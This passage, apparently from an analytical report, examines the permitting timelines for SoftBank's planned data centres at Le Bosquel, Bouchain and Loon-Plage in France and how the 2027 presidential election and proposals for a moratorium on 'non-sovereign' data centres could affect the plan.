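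Residents would therefore have at least two chances to comment at Le Bosquel, before and after the permit application. They could also challenge the permits in court. The status could save SoftBank the most time where the local plan needs changing, but the impact study and the public inquiry would still take months.

The same officials may also be handling many other applications. According to Chang, the pledges at Choose France would together add about 10 GW, and SoftBank's first phase is less than a third of that.

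### Bouchain, Dunkirk and further sites

There are far fewer public records about SoftBank's other two sites. In September, the CNDP announced only two new requests of this kind, one for Le Bosquel and one for a waste plant in Poitiers.

At Bouchain, SoftBank's known position is still the one that EDF announced on 30 May, as preferred bidder for a construction lease.

Loon-Plage is the greater concern because it accounts for over half of the first phase. If SoftBank asked the CNDP for a consultation there in December 2026 and the process took the average nine months, it could apply for permits in September 2027. If the permits then took a year and construction took two, SoftBank would finish in autumn 2030. That would miss Macron's target of mid-2030 but meet SoftBank's 2031 deadline, with only a few months to spare if the company meant the start of that year.

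Six months after Son said that SoftBank was evaluating more sites, the extension still has no known location, date or additional partner. SoftBank never gave a deadline for that part of the plan, but any new site would have to go through the same studies and consultations as the first three.

### What the 2027 election could change

French voters will choose Macron's successor in spring 2027, at about the time Silver Bands is likely to apply for its first permit at Le Bosquel. The next president's government will therefore probably make most of the state's binding decisions on the plan.

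That government will have influence at all three sites. The state owns EDF, the landlord at Bouchain. It also controls the port of Dunkirk, and a model lease from Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque (2026) indicates that the president appoints the port's chief executive by decree. CC2SO owns the land at Le Bosquel, but the government-appointed prefect decides on the environmental permit.

None of the main political camps opposes data centres in principle, judging by the positions Kloetzli collects. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister running for president, wants to invest heavily in AI and warns that France and the EU could become vassals in the field. Jordan Bardella of the National Rally calls AI a major question of national sovereignty, and his party has supported faster permits. A government led by either could keep SoftBank's plan largely as it is, though both would have reason to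 ask for more French control.

The greater risk to SoftBank comes from the left, where politicians have proposed a moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres. If they defined that term by ownership, the moratorium would certainly cover SoftBank's sites and would stop most of the industry's expansion. Projects backed by non-European companies account for more than 90% of the electrical capacity reserved for French data centres, according to a parliamentary inquiry that Kloetzli cites. A president who wanted the moratorium would probably need a majority in the National Assembly, and would have to explain how the land and grid capacity should be used instead.

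Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, told Kloetzli that digital sovereignty means controlling one's most critical dependencies, not being self-sufficient. Under this looser definition, a new government could let SoftBank build but require it to reserve computing power for European users or give a French company a larger stake.

SoftBank could protect itself by signing leases and a grid agreement before the election, since a new government might then have to pay compensation if it stopped the project. But it cannot complete the permit procedure at Le Bosquel by then, and it cannot sign the final lease at Bouchain without permits.

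The extension is more vulnerable to a change of president than the first phase. A new president who wanted to limit the plan could decline to offer SoftBank more sites, or fast-track status for them, without having to cancel anything.
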